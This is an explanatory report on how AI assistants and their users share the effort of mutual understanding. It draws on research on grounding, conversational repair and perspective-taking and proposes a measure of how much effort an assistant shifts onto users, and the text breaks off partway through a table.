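# How AI assistants divide the work of mutual understanding with their users

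## How people make sure they understand each other

People often leave details out of their requests to AI assistants. Suppose a user asks for a program that checks the entries in a web form but doesn't name a programming language, and the assistant writes the whole program in Python. The user, who wanted something that runs in a browser, replies, "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python." *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply as an example of how people correct such mistakes.

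The user could have named the language at the start, or the assistant could have asked, which would have taken a short question and a one-word answer. Instead, the user looked through a useless program, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a second message. If the user had wanted Python, a question would have wasted their time, so guessing isn't a fault in itself. The important question is how the work divides over many such exchanges, and whether assistants trained on human preferences leave too much of it to their users, who must then write fuller requests, read longer answers, notice misunderstandings and correct them.

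Developers make an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The result is a language model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers then fine-tune the model to reproduce good replies to sample requests. In preference training, people or other models compare several responses to the same request, and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. They either use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model based on a score for each response, or optimise the model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Many developers also add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Shaikh and colleagues describe conversational models as trained mainly to follow instructions, and point out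 that dialogue takes more. It takes experiments to find out whether preference training in particular discourages questions.

Since the 1960s, psychologists and sociologists have studied how two people divide the work of understanding each other. This report uses their terms and compares AI assistants against their findings.

### Common ground and grounding

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark and his co-authors. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare a conversation to a piano duet. The players have to agree on the piece and keep time with each other, and both require a great deal of shared information. In conversation, this information is the *common ground*, meaning what the participants know or assume and believe each other to know or assume. The second part of the definition matters because people can know the same thing without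 realizing it. If two colleagues each know that the office shuts at noon on Friday, but neither knows that the other knows it, neither can safely say "before it shuts" without giving the time.

Common ground grows as people talk, but not automatically. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, imagine Ann telling Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and miss it. He may hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then hold different beliefs about what they share, and those beliefs may diverge further as they keep talking. They guard against this through *grounding*, the joint process of establishing that Bob has understood Ann well enough for the purpose at hand. Any move that serves this process is a *grounding act*, such as a nod, a correction, or a *clarification request*,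 which is a question about what the other person meant.

Clark and Schaefer's *grounding criterion* is met when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People don't aim at perfect understanding, and how much they need depends on their purpose. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) gives the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. If she means to find the house, she will make sure she understands every detail. If she is only making conversation at a party, she can leave many of the details unchecked. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit to be right, repeated the number back more than 70% of the time.

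On this account, every contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the *presentation* phase, the speaker presents an utterance for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance* phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker registers that evidence. Clark and Brennan describe a recorded exchange in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". Although he spoke his whole question in the first turn, he hadn't succeeded in asking it until she began her answer, because before then neither of them could assume she knew what he wanted.

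She also asked for no more than she needed. A listener may not notice an utterance, may notice it without hearing it properly, may hear the words without grasping what the speaker meant, or may understand it. Clark and Brennan take it that she had understood the beginning of the question and had trouble only with the end, so she asked only about the end.

### What counts as evidence of understanding

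Several earlier theories of discourse assumed that speakers count themselves understood unless they see signs of trouble. Clark and Brennan argue that people ask for more than this, since otherwise they would often accept things with little justification. People look for positive evidence. Clark and Schaefer list five kinds, running roughly from weakest to strongest:

- continued attention, such as an unbroken gaze;
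- starting on the next contribution that would be relevant;
- acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh";
- demonstration, such as a paraphrase of what the speaker meant;
- display, meaning a word-for-word repetition.

Starting a relevant next turn is the most common way of accepting what someone has said, and it counts as evidence of understanding for reasons that bear directly on assistants. Suppose someone asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, and the other person says about a hundred miles. By answering, the listener passes up the chance to ask for a repeat or an explanation. The answer also shows that the listener heard a question, and naming a distance partly shows which question they heard. A listener who had misheard would probably have said something odd, and the asker would have noticed. This evidence takes no extra words, because the listener had to answer anyway. Clark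 and Schaefer rank a nod above a relevant reply, but their ranking is only rough, because a reply can show in some detail what the listener took the speaker to mean, which a nod can't.

The relevant next turn also keeps the process from going on forever. If each "uh huh" needed an "uh huh" in return, the acknowledgements would never end. Clark and Schaefer argue that people avoid this by expecting weaker evidence at each step. In one of their recordings, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener accepts the "yes" by moving on to "thanks very much".

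Such evidence can mislead. As Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note, listeners who move on signal that they believe they have understood, but they may be mistaken or insincere. They may pretend to understand because a question could offend the speaker or expose their own ignorance, and because asking takes extra turns. With an assistant, the main risk is an honest misunderstanding. A fluent answer looks like a relevant next turn, so users naturally take it as a sign that the assistant understood the request. In the web-form case, the mistake was easy to see because Python doesn't look like JavaScript. But when an assistant guesses wrong about who will read a summary or what a letter is meant to achieve, the text may show no obvious sign of the mistake.

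### Repair

People guess wrongly too. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a speaker asks who "evaluates the property", and the listener answers that the building society's surveyor does. The speaker replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". As in the exchange about JavaScript, the request has two readings, the listener confidently answers one of them, and the speaker corrects the misunderstanding in the third turn.

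Correcting a problem of hearing, wording or understanding is *repair*. The classic account comes from three sociologists, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, who studied a large collection of taped conversations. They separate the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it, and they find all four combinations:

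- The speaker does both, as in "this year I mean this quarter".
- The listener starts and the speaker completes. Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan says "Well he was."
- The speaker starts and the listener completes. A speaker can't think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- The listener does both. A speaker says that a group was "playing around", and the listener puts in "fooling around".

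The four kinds of repair are far from equally common. Speakers start most repairs themselves and finish most of those within the same turn. They also get the first chances to do so, while they are still talking and then in the brief gap after they stop. Listeners seldom interrupt to start a repair, and they often wait a moment longer than they need to, which gives the speaker another chance. When listeners do start one, they usually point to the trouble and let the speaker fix it, even when they plainly know the answer. In one example, Ken says he likes the waiter over there. Al, who can see the person, says only "Wait-er?", and Ken says "Waitress, sorry".

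Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean a feature of how turns and sequences are organised, and they explicitly exclude speakers' motives. Clark and Brennan later added an explanation based on effort. They grant that the pattern has many causes and argue that its effect is to save the pair work. A speaker who notices a slip can fix it in a few words without giving up the turn. If the listener has to start the repair, the pair need at least one turn to point out the problem and another to fix it, and until then further talk can build on the mistake. The later the repair, the more they have to undo. The property question and the JavaScript request were both cleared up in the third turn, after a complete answer to the wrong question.

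Listeners start repairs very often. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, sampled 48.5 hours of informal talk among families and friends in 12 languages, one of them a sign language. They counted 2,053 repairs started by listeners, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners used the same three tools: an open question such as "Huh?", a question about one part of what the other person had said ("Who?"), or a guess for the other person to confirm ("she had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific form they could manage, even though saying "Huh?" every time and letting the other person sort it out would have taken them less effort. In the researchers' statistical model, the probability of an open question was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when noise had interfered with the original remark,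 which is when a listener has least to be specific about. On average, the question and its solution together were no longer than the utterance they repaired.

A person who makes this kind of clarification request asks for little and does some of the work of making it easy to answer.

### The tangram experiment

The best-known measurements of people building common ground come from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs. In their experiment, two students sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 cards. The cards showed tangram figures, which are black shapes that look vaguely like people or objects and have no ordinary names. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put her own cards in that order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time. Across eight pairs,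 the matchers got only 2% of the 576 placements wrong.

The directors used an average of 41 words per figure on trial 1 and 8 on trial 6, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements on trial 1 and in 3% on trial 6. The share of placements that needed only a plain reference from the director and an "okay" from the matcher rose from 18% to 84%. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating" with two arms stuck out in front. On the second trial the director called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object, and by the end called it "the ice skater".

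The matchers also helped choose these names. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether he meant "the guy that's pointing to the left again". The director agreed, and on the next trial he used her description instead of his own.

Having fewer cards left to tell apart also shortens descriptions, but it does not fully explain why they get shorter. The last card in a trial needs hardly any description because it is the only one left, and on trial 1 the word count fell by 4.6 with each position in the array. On trial 6 it fell by only 0.4 per position, although the number of remaining cards shrank in the same way, because by then each pair had settled on names that worked whichever other cards remained. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer, who devised the original version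 of the task, that speakers who refer to the same thing repeatedly shorten their descriptions only if the listener can talk back.

The pattern has held up in other studies, although sixteen undergraduates at one university are a small sample and the task demanded accuracy, which pushes people towards more checking than casual talk needs. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) ran the same task with 32 groups of three students, and the average time per trial fell from 340 seconds to 49. They also list other replications and studies that confirmed predictions of the theory, including one on partners with unequal expertise.

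They ran their own experiment to find out whom common ground belongs to. After six trials with one matcher, the director started again with a second. Their first trial took 70 seconds if the new matcher had sat silently beside the director throughout, 196 seconds if the new matcher knew nothing, and 217 seconds if the new matcher had overheard the talk without seeing the figures. It took 128 seconds if the new matcher had watched by video from the next room, with the director's knowledge, and had seen and heard everything the silent matcher had. The video group came from a different university, which weakens the comparison a little, though the groups hadn't differed on the first six trials. Equal information was evidently not enough, because the director and the new matcher also had to be confident that they shared it, and they got that confidence from having been parties to the same conversation.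 A user who opens a new conversation with an assistant that keeps no record of earlier ones has to build common ground from the beginning again.

### Least collaborative effort

Older theories held that speakers follow a principle of least effort, using the shortest phrase that will let the listener pick out what they mean. The philosopher Paul Grice's maxims were similar, holding that speakers should be brief and give as much information as the exchange requires, but no more. In these theories, a speaker's work ends once they have delivered an adequate phrase, much as if they were writing to a distant reader.

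Real speakers constantly break this rule. They say "what's-his-name" and fill in the name afterwards, or try a description they doubt and wait to see whether it works. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give three reasons why speakers don't put more effort into the first attempt. There may be no time to plan a better phrase. The phrase may be too complicated to take in at once, so the speaker has to give it in instalments. Or the speaker may not know what the listener will recognise, which planning can't fix.

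They replaced it with the *principle of least collaborative effort*, under which the participants try to minimise the total work they both do, from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. If speakers followed least effort, they would always produce the shortest proper phrase that identifies the object. Under least collaborative effort, a speaker may knowingly offer an inadequate phrase if the pair can fix it together with less work than the speaker would need to perfect it alone. The tangram transcripts contain many such phrases, mostly in the early trials, as the principle predicts.

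The same principle can justify a vague request to an assistant. A user who doesn't know which details matter may do better to send a rough version and let the assistant ask questions, but this only works if the assistant does ask or guesses well. People are supposed to minimise their combined effort, but the principle includes no rate for weighing one person's effort against the other's, which matters for anyone applying it to machines. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted words, turns and requests, which are only proxies for effort.

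### The eleven costs of grounding

Clark and Brennan break the effort down into eleven costs. Two fall on the speaker, two on the addressee, and seven on both.

| Cost | What it consists of | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning and replanning what to say | Speaker |
| Production | Speaking, typing or writing it | Speaker |
| Reception | Listening or reading, and waiting while the other produces a turn | Addressee |
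| Understanding | Working out the words, ideas and missing context | Addressee |
| Start-up | Getting the other's attention and opening the exchange | Both |
| Delay | Holding up an utterance to plan or revise it | Both |
| Asynchrony | Doing without precise timing, for example of an "uh huh" | Both |
| Speaker change | Handing over the turn | Both |
| Display | Pointing at things, showing them, or looking at the other person | Both |
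| Fault | Making a mistake, with the misunderstanding or embarrassment that follows | Both |
| Repair | Putting a mistake right | Both |

People trade these kinds of effort off against one another. In the opening example, the user put a little less effort into formulation by not naming the programming language. This led to more effort in reception, because the user had to read a useless program, and in repair, because the user had to write a correction and read a second version. A question from the assistant would have added two changes of speaker and very little other effort.

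The effort needed to reach understanding also varies with the medium. Face to face, talking is quick and changing speakers is easy, while typing is slow and a typed "okay" is hard to time. In a study by Philip Cohen, tutors taught students to assemble a water pump. Over the telephone, the tutors first got the student to find a part ("now there's a little plastic blue cap"), waited for a "yep", and only then said what to do with it. At a keyboard, they put the part and the instruction into a single message. Clark and Brennan's explanation is that changing speakers takes more effort at a keyboard, so the tutors put more into each turn and checked less often. Repairing misunderstandings also takes more effort, especially when replies come late. On the discussion site Reddit, people widely start repairs but often leave them unfinished, according to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*.

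A chat with an assistant is typed, so some of the same pressure towards long turns and few checks would exist even if the user were typing to a person. But Clark and Brennan drew up their list for two people who each find writing tiring. An assistant can produce a thousand words in seconds without the effort that keeps a human writer brief, while reading and understanding still take the user as much effort as before. Typing and training could therefore each lead an assistant to write at length and seldom ask questions. To tell their effects apart, researchers need to compare assistants with people who type to each other as well as with people who talk.

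## How two people share the effort of understanding

Two people save effort when each step goes to the person who finds it easier, even if one of them ends up doing most of the work. Suppose a woman is helping her father with a printer over the phone. He can read out the error message in ten seconds, while she might spend minutes guessing what it says. She can look up what the message means much faster than he can. They do the least work in total if he reads and she searches.

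People do seem to take on more of the work when their partner can do less. When two people sit on opposite sides of a table, "the cup on the left" is ambiguous, and one of them has to imagine the other's view. Psychologists call this *perspective-taking*, and they call people *egocentric* when they rely on their own view instead. *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* (Loy and Demberg, 2023) reviews studies in which speakers took their partner's viewpoint more often if the partner had poor spatial abilities or couldn't reply. People have to judge what a partner can do before they can adjust their own share of the work.

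### Evidence that people neglect each other's viewpoint

Some psychologists doubt that people make this judgement reliably. Their best-known evidence comes from a task in which a director tells a matcher which objects to move around a grid. The matcher can see every object, but covers hide some from the director. Suppose the grid holds a cassette tape and a roll of sticky tape, and the director can see only one of them. If the director asks for "the tape", the matcher should choose the one they can both see.

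Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced this version of the task in 2000 and published a larger challenge in 2003. Their director was a confederate of the experimenters who used scripted instructions. *The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021) reports that matchers in the 2003 study tried to move the hidden object in 30% of the ambiguous cases. Each matcher faced four such cases, and 71% of matchers made the mistake at least once. Matchers also looked at the hidden object more often and for longer than their usual eye movements would predict.

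Speakers can be egocentric too. Horton and Keysar found in 1996 that speakers under time pressure stopped considering what they knew about the listener's view and gave instructions from their own, according to *Are you thinking what I’m thinking?*, a study of perspective-taking in a language game. Keysar and others concluded that people start from their own perspective and adjust towards the other person's only as far as time and attention allow. If so, how two people divide the work may depend more on mental limits than on a sensible judgement about who should do what.

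Hawkins and colleagues summarise several criticisms of the director task. People usually build common ground bit by bit, whereas the grid presents it all at once. The hidden object often fitted the director's words better than the intended one did. For example, when the director asked for "the bottom block", the block at the very bottom was hidden from the director. The 2003 study also had no condition in which the director could see both objects, so nobody can tell how many more mistakes matchers would have made if they had ignored the director's view altogether. In other experiments, eye movements showed that listeners were sensitive to the speaker's view from the first moments of an instruction, when egocentric bias should be strongest.

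Many of the mistakes also seem to happen because listeners don't make an inference they are able to make. In *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?*, Wang, Ciranova and colleagues (2020) gave listeners an introductory example that worked through the whole chain of reasoning about the speaker's view. This greatly improved their performance, although they still made some egocentric errors.

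### A model of the division of labour

Hawkins and colleagues explain the matchers' mistakes differently. Matchers may reasonably expect the director to be specific, and so put little effort into tracking what the director can see. A director who reads out vague instructions breaks that expectation. Hawkins and colleagues made this argument precise with a *resource-rational* model, which assumes that people weigh the benefit of thinking harder against the effort it takes.

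The model starts with a simple listener who takes words literally and chooses at random among the objects that fit them. A speaker scores each possible description by how well it would work on this listener, minus the effort of producing it:

value of a description = log P(listener picks the target) − cost of the description

Covers complicate this, because the speaker doesn't know what is behind them. A speaker who fully takes the listener's perspective averages the value over all the objects that might be hidden. A fully egocentric speaker counts only the visible ones. The model lets speakers fall anywhere in between, with a weight *w*<sub>S</sub> from 0 (egocentric) to 1 (full perspective-taking):

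value = *w*<sub>S</sub> × (value allowing for hidden objects) + (1 − *w*<sub>S</sub>) × (value counting visible objects only)

The listener also has a weight, *w*<sub>L</sub>. When it is 1, the listener never chooses an object that the speaker can't see. When it is 0, the listener ignores the speaker's view and, if a visible and a hidden object both fit the description, picks the hidden one half the time.

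The two weights interact, because speakers have less reason to be specific when they expect more perspective-taking from their listener. Suppose objects come in four shapes, four colours and four textures, and one object, equally likely to be any of the 64 combinations, is hidden from the speaker. The speaker wants the listener to pick the only square the speaker can see. If the listener is fully egocentric (a weight of 0), "the square" succeeds 87.5% of the time, because a quarter of the possible hidden objects are squares and the listener picks wrongly in half of those cases. "The blue square" raises the success rate to about 97%, a gain of roughly nine percentage points. If the listener's weight is 0.5, "the square" succeeds about 94% of the time and adding the colour gains only about five points. If the weight is 1, adding the colour gains nothing.

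Neither person knows the other's weight for certain, so each averages over the weights that the other might be using. Each then chooses how much perspective-taking to do. For the speaker, the quantity to maximise is

*U*(*w*<sub>S</sub>) = E[P(listener picks the target)] − β × *w*<sub>S</sub>

where E stands for that average and β is the cost of perspective-taking. The listener's formula is the same with *w*<sub>L</sub> in place of *w*<sub>S</sub>.

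If perspective-taking requires no effort (β = 0), both people should do as much of it as possible. In the researchers' simulation with β at 0.2, the best perspective-taking weights were 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener. At 0.36, the simulated speaker switched from "the square" to "the blue square". It didn't switch to "the blue checked square" until 0.72, so extra effort between those two points would not have changed what it said. At much higher values of β, the best weight fell to zero. Some neglect of a partner's viewpoint can therefore be a sensible choice. The time pressure in Horton and Keysar's experiment fits this account, since it makes perspective-taking more effortful.

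### Speakers with and without a script

Hawkins and colleagues first tested the speaker's side of the model, analysing 83 pairs of people who communicated online by typing. The director had to identify one object in a three-by-three grid, and on half of the 24 trials, curtains hid part of the grid from the director. When the target's shape was unique among the visible objects, naming the shape would have been enough to single it out. But directors used an average of 1.3 more words when there were curtains, mostly to add the object's texture and sometimes its colour. Without curtains, a visible object of the same shape as the target added 0.6 words.

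Matchers chose wrongly on only 2.5% of trials. Directors made an extra effort to account for objects they couldn't see, which is hard to explain if people simply describe things from their own view. But when the researchers fitted their model to the data, the directors' weight was close to 1, which means nearly full perspective-taking rather than the compromise the model predicts when thinking takes effort. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for the effort to matter.

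Their second experiment used the harder materials from the 2003 study, a four-by-four grid with five hidden cells. In the scripted condition, the original wording appeared automatically in the director's chat box on the critical trials. In the unscripted condition, directors could write anything except grid positions. Across the 116 pairs analyzed, matchers wrongly moved the hidden object in 51% of critical trials with scripted instructions and in 20% with unscripted ones.

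People who were free to choose their words didn't talk like the script. One wrote "the clear audio cassette tape" when only one visible object could be called a tape. Independent judges rated how well each description fitted the intended object and the hidden one. The scripted descriptions fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, whereas the unscripted descriptions fitted the intended object much better, even though the directors didn't know what the hidden object was. The mistakes in the 2003 study therefore came from people dealing with an unusually unhelpful partner, whose instructions were ambiguous.

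Matchers still made errors in a fifth of the unscripted cases. Three of the eight sets of objects accounted for most of these errors. The worst involved two brushes so alike that almost no added detail would have told them apart. The director's extra work there was wasted because only the matcher could see which details mattered.

The evidence that listeners adjust to their partner is weaker. Over the four critical trials, the error rate for both conditions combined fell from 43% to 30%. The model predicts that matchers with a scripted director should gradually catch up as they learn that the director is doing little to help, but there was no sign that errors fell faster in the scripted condition. Matchers were also told about each mistake and had to try again, so ordinary practice could explain the improvement. *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking* (Samuel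 and Cole, 2025) likewise points to some evidence that the bias fades as people practise taking different viewpoints.

### Joint effort or individual effort

Davies (2006) raises a different objection in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, arguing that people do try to save effort, but that each person minimises their own rather than the pair's, sometimes to the detriment of their partner and the task. On this view, directors in the tangram experiment offered rough descriptions because that saved them the work of producing better ones. Davies reads an experiment by Schober in the same way. Its directors began by describing objects from the matcher's viewpoint and moved over time to descriptions that didn't depend on where either person sat. Schober took this change to save effort for the pair. It certainly saved the directors some work, but nobody measured its effect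 on the pair's total effort.

To test the idea, Davies analysed 32 recorded dialogues, about four hours of speech, in which 16 people took turns guiding a partner along a route on a map. The partners' maps differed slightly, with about eight of every eleven landmarks appearing on both. Davies coded the effort behind each move on a four-level scale, from brief acknowledgements at the bottom to new questions and suggestions at the top. Davies also coded omissions, such as failing to check whether the partner's map showed a landmark.

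In one extract, a guide directs his partner to the top of a youth hostel without checking that it is on the partner's map. The partner says, "There is no youth hostel." The guide carries on with "Then about three inches", and the partner has to ask where the youth hostel was. The guide saved himself a short question at the start, so his partner had to clear up the confusion.

The dialogues didn't get shorter or take less effort as people gained experience, although Davies had expected them to under the principle of least collaborative effort. The routes did become more accurate, and people less often skipped a check that was needed. None of eight measures of effort or collaboration was significantly related to accuracy across the dialogues. But routes were more accurate when the two people shared the high-effort moves more evenly, with a correlation of 0.82.

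These results are less damaging to the joint principle than they look. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs saved effort by reusing names for the same figures, while the map task brought new content each time, and Davies acknowledges that this probably explains why effort didn't fall. The finding about balance doesn't favor either principle, because Davies derives the same prediction from both. It also fits the idea that whoever can do a step with the least effort should do it, since each person had landmarks that the other couldn't see and neither could easily do the other's share. And the scale measures effort by the type of move a person makes, which only roughly indicates how hard they are working.

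People also sometimes make more effort than they have to. For example, the listeners studied by Dingemanse and colleagues asked specific questions when they could have just said "Huh?"

Still, Davies identifies a real gap between the two ideas, and it also appears in the model of Hawkins and colleagues. They describe people as minimising joint effort, but in their formula each person counts the partner's success and subtracts only their own effort of perspective-taking. Two people who share a goal can therefore each behave sensibly by this formula and still divide the work badly. Suppose a speaker could prevent a misunderstanding with two seconds of thought, or leave the listener to resolve it with ten. If the speaker is sure that the listener will manage, the formula favours leaving it to the listener, and the pair spends eight seconds more than necessary.

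### When the partner is a machine

If people divide the work according to what they expect of each other, their beliefs about a machine should change how much of the work they do. Two sets of experiments, published twelve years apart, both found such a change, but in opposite directions.

In *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*, Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) had people respond to recorded requests from a simulated partner seated at various positions around a virtual table. A request such as "give me the folder on the right" could mean the listener's right or the partner's. Listeners who consistently used the partner's viewpoint took longer to respond the further it was from their own, so using it took extra effort. More people adopted the partner's viewpoint when they believed the partner was a computer than when they believed it was a real person. Loy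 and Demberg report that 52% of listeners who believed their partner was a computer mostly took its viewpoint. Duran and colleagues proposed that people did more of the work because they thought a computer was less able to do its share.

Loy and Demberg ran a similar task online in 2021 and 2022. Listeners heard a request for one of two identical objects while the partner's figure sat either beside them or across the table. The partner was always a recording, but in the first two experiments some listeners believed they were working with another person and others with a computer program, which had a synthetic voice. In the third, everyone had a computer partner, with either an old-fashioned start-up screen and a crude voice or a modern screen and a better voice. The researchers classed listeners as egocentric if they used their own viewpoint in at least 70% of the trials where the two viewpoints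 differed.

| Experiment | Wording | Partner | Mostly egocentric listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left/right | Human | 108 of 134 (81%) |
| 1 | Left/right | Computer | 125 of 140 (89%) |
| 2 | Front/back | Human | 8 of 99 (8%) |
| 2 | Front/back | Computer | 38 of 121 (31%) |
| 3 | Both | Basic computer | 53 of 138 (38%) |
| 3 | Both | Modern computer | 88 of 146 (60%) |

In all three experiments, listeners did less perspective-taking when they might have thought their partner was better able to do it. The difference was clear in the second and third experiments. In the first, it was small and fell just short of statistical significance, perhaps because telling left from right is hard enough that most people rely on their own perspective whoever their partner is.

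Loy and Demberg reconcile their results with the earlier ones by arguing that people's expectations of computers had risen. In both periods, people did more of the work for a partner they thought less capable. In 2011 that was the computer, but by 2021 people expected a computer to cope well with another viewpoint. Duran and colleagues' design may also have encouraged people to take the partner's viewpoint, because it had more trials in which the viewpoints differed and fewer unrelated trials to disguise the purpose. That could explain a difference in how often people took the partner's viewpoint overall, but it doesn't obviously explain why the effect of having a human or computer partner reversed.

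Another possible explanation for the first two experiments is that people felt less obliged to be considerate towards a machine. The third experiment is the best evidence that expectations matter as well, because people treated the two partners differently even though both were machines. It also avoided the first two experiments' problem of having to exclude many participants who doubted that the partner or the interaction was real. But the basic computer's voice was slightly harder to understand, which may have made people listen more carefully. Only 22% of listeners mostly took the basic computer's viewpoint, compared with 52% for the computer in 2011. Loy and Demberg suggest that differences in design may explain this, or that by 2022 people expected more even from a computer that looked outdated.

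These experiments tested listeners, whereas someone making a request to an assistant is the speaker. Loy and Demberg reviewed research on speakers and found mixed results. In early studies, people giving directions to a robot almost always used the robot's viewpoint, and some even stood up to line themselves up with it. Some later studies found the same tendency, one found no difference between robots and people, and others found the reverse. In one of the studies that found the reverse, Carlson and colleagues (2014) had people describe where an object was. People used fewer words and relied more on their own viewpoint when they addressed a robot figure than when they addressed a human one. The researchers suggested that people prefer to communicate more economically with a robot.

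Users who think an assistant is capable may therefore say less, as the calculation about the squares also suggests. Loy and Demberg collected their data before the release of ChatGPT and expected people to become even more egocentric with computers as the technology improved. Assistants have since become far more capable, and if users' requests get shorter as a result, the assistant has more to find out.

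How it can do so depends on what is missing. The matcher in the director task could work out the right answer by thinking about what the director could see, because everything needed was in view. An assistant can sometimes do something similar, such as checking which programming language a user's existing files are in. But if only the user knows the missing detail, such as who will read a letter, the assistant has to ask or guess. The model leaves out this choice, since its speaker sends one description and its listener picks one object. Hawkins and colleagues note that researchers still need to work out when asking a question is worth the effort compared with giving a more specific description.

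## Defining and measuring a shift of effort onto the user

An assistant leaves its users too much work only if it could have saved them some of that work with reasonable effort and an equally good result. To test this, researchers need estimates of the user's and the assistant's effort, and a baseline to compare them with.

### Who pays in a text chat

Most of the eleven costs that Clark and Brennan list fall on the user of a chat assistant. The user plans a request, types it and often rewords it. Clark and Brennan note that some media let people revise a message in private and look back over earlier ones. A chat window allows both, so users can take as long as they like over a request without an awkward silence, and nobody else sees their discarded drafts.

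A long answer can shift effort onto the user, who has to spend time reading what the assistant wrote with almost no effort.

Some of the work that two people would share also falls mainly on the user. The user may have to explain the background again in a new conversation, and has to paste in an error message or describe what is on the screen. The user usually has to notice a misunderstanding, because only the user knows what they meant, and lives with the consequences if nobody notices.

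### A definition of cost shifting

The joint cost of an exchange is

C = U + λA

where U is the user's effort, A is the assistant's effort and λ (lambda) is a weight that converts the assistant's effort into the user's. If U is in seconds of the user's time and A is in cents of computing, λ is the number of seconds that one cent is worth. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, that is 1.2 seconds. Time that the user spends waiting belongs in U. The weight on a single word of output will be tiny, but it shouldn't be zero, or the best assistant would be one that ran a thousand searches to spare the user a second of reading.

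A *policy* is a rule for how the assistant responds in each situation, such as always guessing, or asking whenever two readings of a request seem equally likely. *Cost shifting* is the user effort under the assistant's actual policy beyond what the policy with the lowest joint cost would require for an equally good result:

cost shifting = U(actual policy) − U(policy with the lowest C)

The comparison has to cover many similar requests, because a single transcript can't show whether guessing was a good policy. A guess that happens to be right always looks better in hindsight than a question. The alternative policy must use only what the assistant could have known at the time.

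An assistant can waste effort without shifting any onto the user. For example, it might run needless searches while the user does something else, which increases their combined effort but not the user's effort. A user can also do most of the work without any effort having been shifted onto them, if every other way of dividing the work would have taken more combined effort or produced a worse result.

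Equal shares of effort are therefore the wrong standard, as they would be for the woman helping her father with a printer. It also isn't clear what an equal share would be with a chat assistant. An assistant could make the shares more equal by working more slowly, but that wouldn't help anyone.

### Precedents for the definition

This definition is a new proposal, but other researchers have used similar ideas. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, also start from least collaborative effort. They measure the cost of a session as

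C = user tokens + 0.5 × agent tokens

where tokens are words or pieces of words. The user's tokens stand for the effort of writing and the agent's for the effort of reading, which gets a lower weight because reading is usually faster. Both terms describe work that the user does, so in the notation above the whole formula is an estimate of U, and the 0.5 is not the same thing as λ.

In three kinds of task that people did with an AI agent, and a fourth in which students analysed data with a chat assistant, sessions with equally good results often differed in effort by a factor of ten or more. Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality band, effort ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a factor of about 70. A success rate can miss differences this large. However, the gap doesn't measure how much effort was shifted onto users, because they had different trips in mind and some trips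 take more planning than others.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a precedent for measuring an excess over a reference policy. Its test gives an assistant an ambiguous request from a simulated user and scores the whole dialogue. The assistant gets one point for settling on the right meaning, minus penalties for the tokens it uses and for things like unhelpful questions. Its *regret* is the difference between its score and that of a reference planner that works from a list of the possible meanings. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning in 74% of dialogues and GPT-4.1 in 79%, but their scores were −4.24 and 0.66. Most of that gap arose because K2-Think V2's token penalty was about 40 times as large as GPT-4.1's.

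This scoring doesn't count the user's words, so a short question that takes a paragraph to answer would score as low effort. *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a 2026 paper on training assistants to anticipate users' replies, uses a broader formula. It adds the number of user turns, the user's tokens and the assistant's visible tokens, each taken as a share of a maximum and weighted separately. The formula doesn't count hidden drafts, which makes sense for measuring the user's effort but leaves out A.

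### A timed example

Suppose a user types 40 words a minute and reads 240, so typing a word takes 1.5 seconds and reading one takes 0.25 seconds. The user sends a 20-word request with two equally likely interpretations. A full answer is 300 words long.

If the assistant guesses, the user spends 30 seconds typing the request and 75 seconds reading the answer. In half of cases the guess is wrong, and the user spends another 37.5 seconds typing a 25-word correction and 75 seconds reading a second 300-word answer. On average, guessing takes about 161 seconds of the user's time.

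Alternatively, the assistant could ask a 15-word question. The user reads it in about 4 seconds, types an 8-word reply in 12 seconds, and then reads the right answer, which brings the total to about 121 seconds. Or the assistant could try to cover every possibility by writing three full versions. The user then types nothing more but reads 900 words, for a total of about 255 seconds.

| Policy | Words the user types | Words the user reads | User's time | Time above asking |
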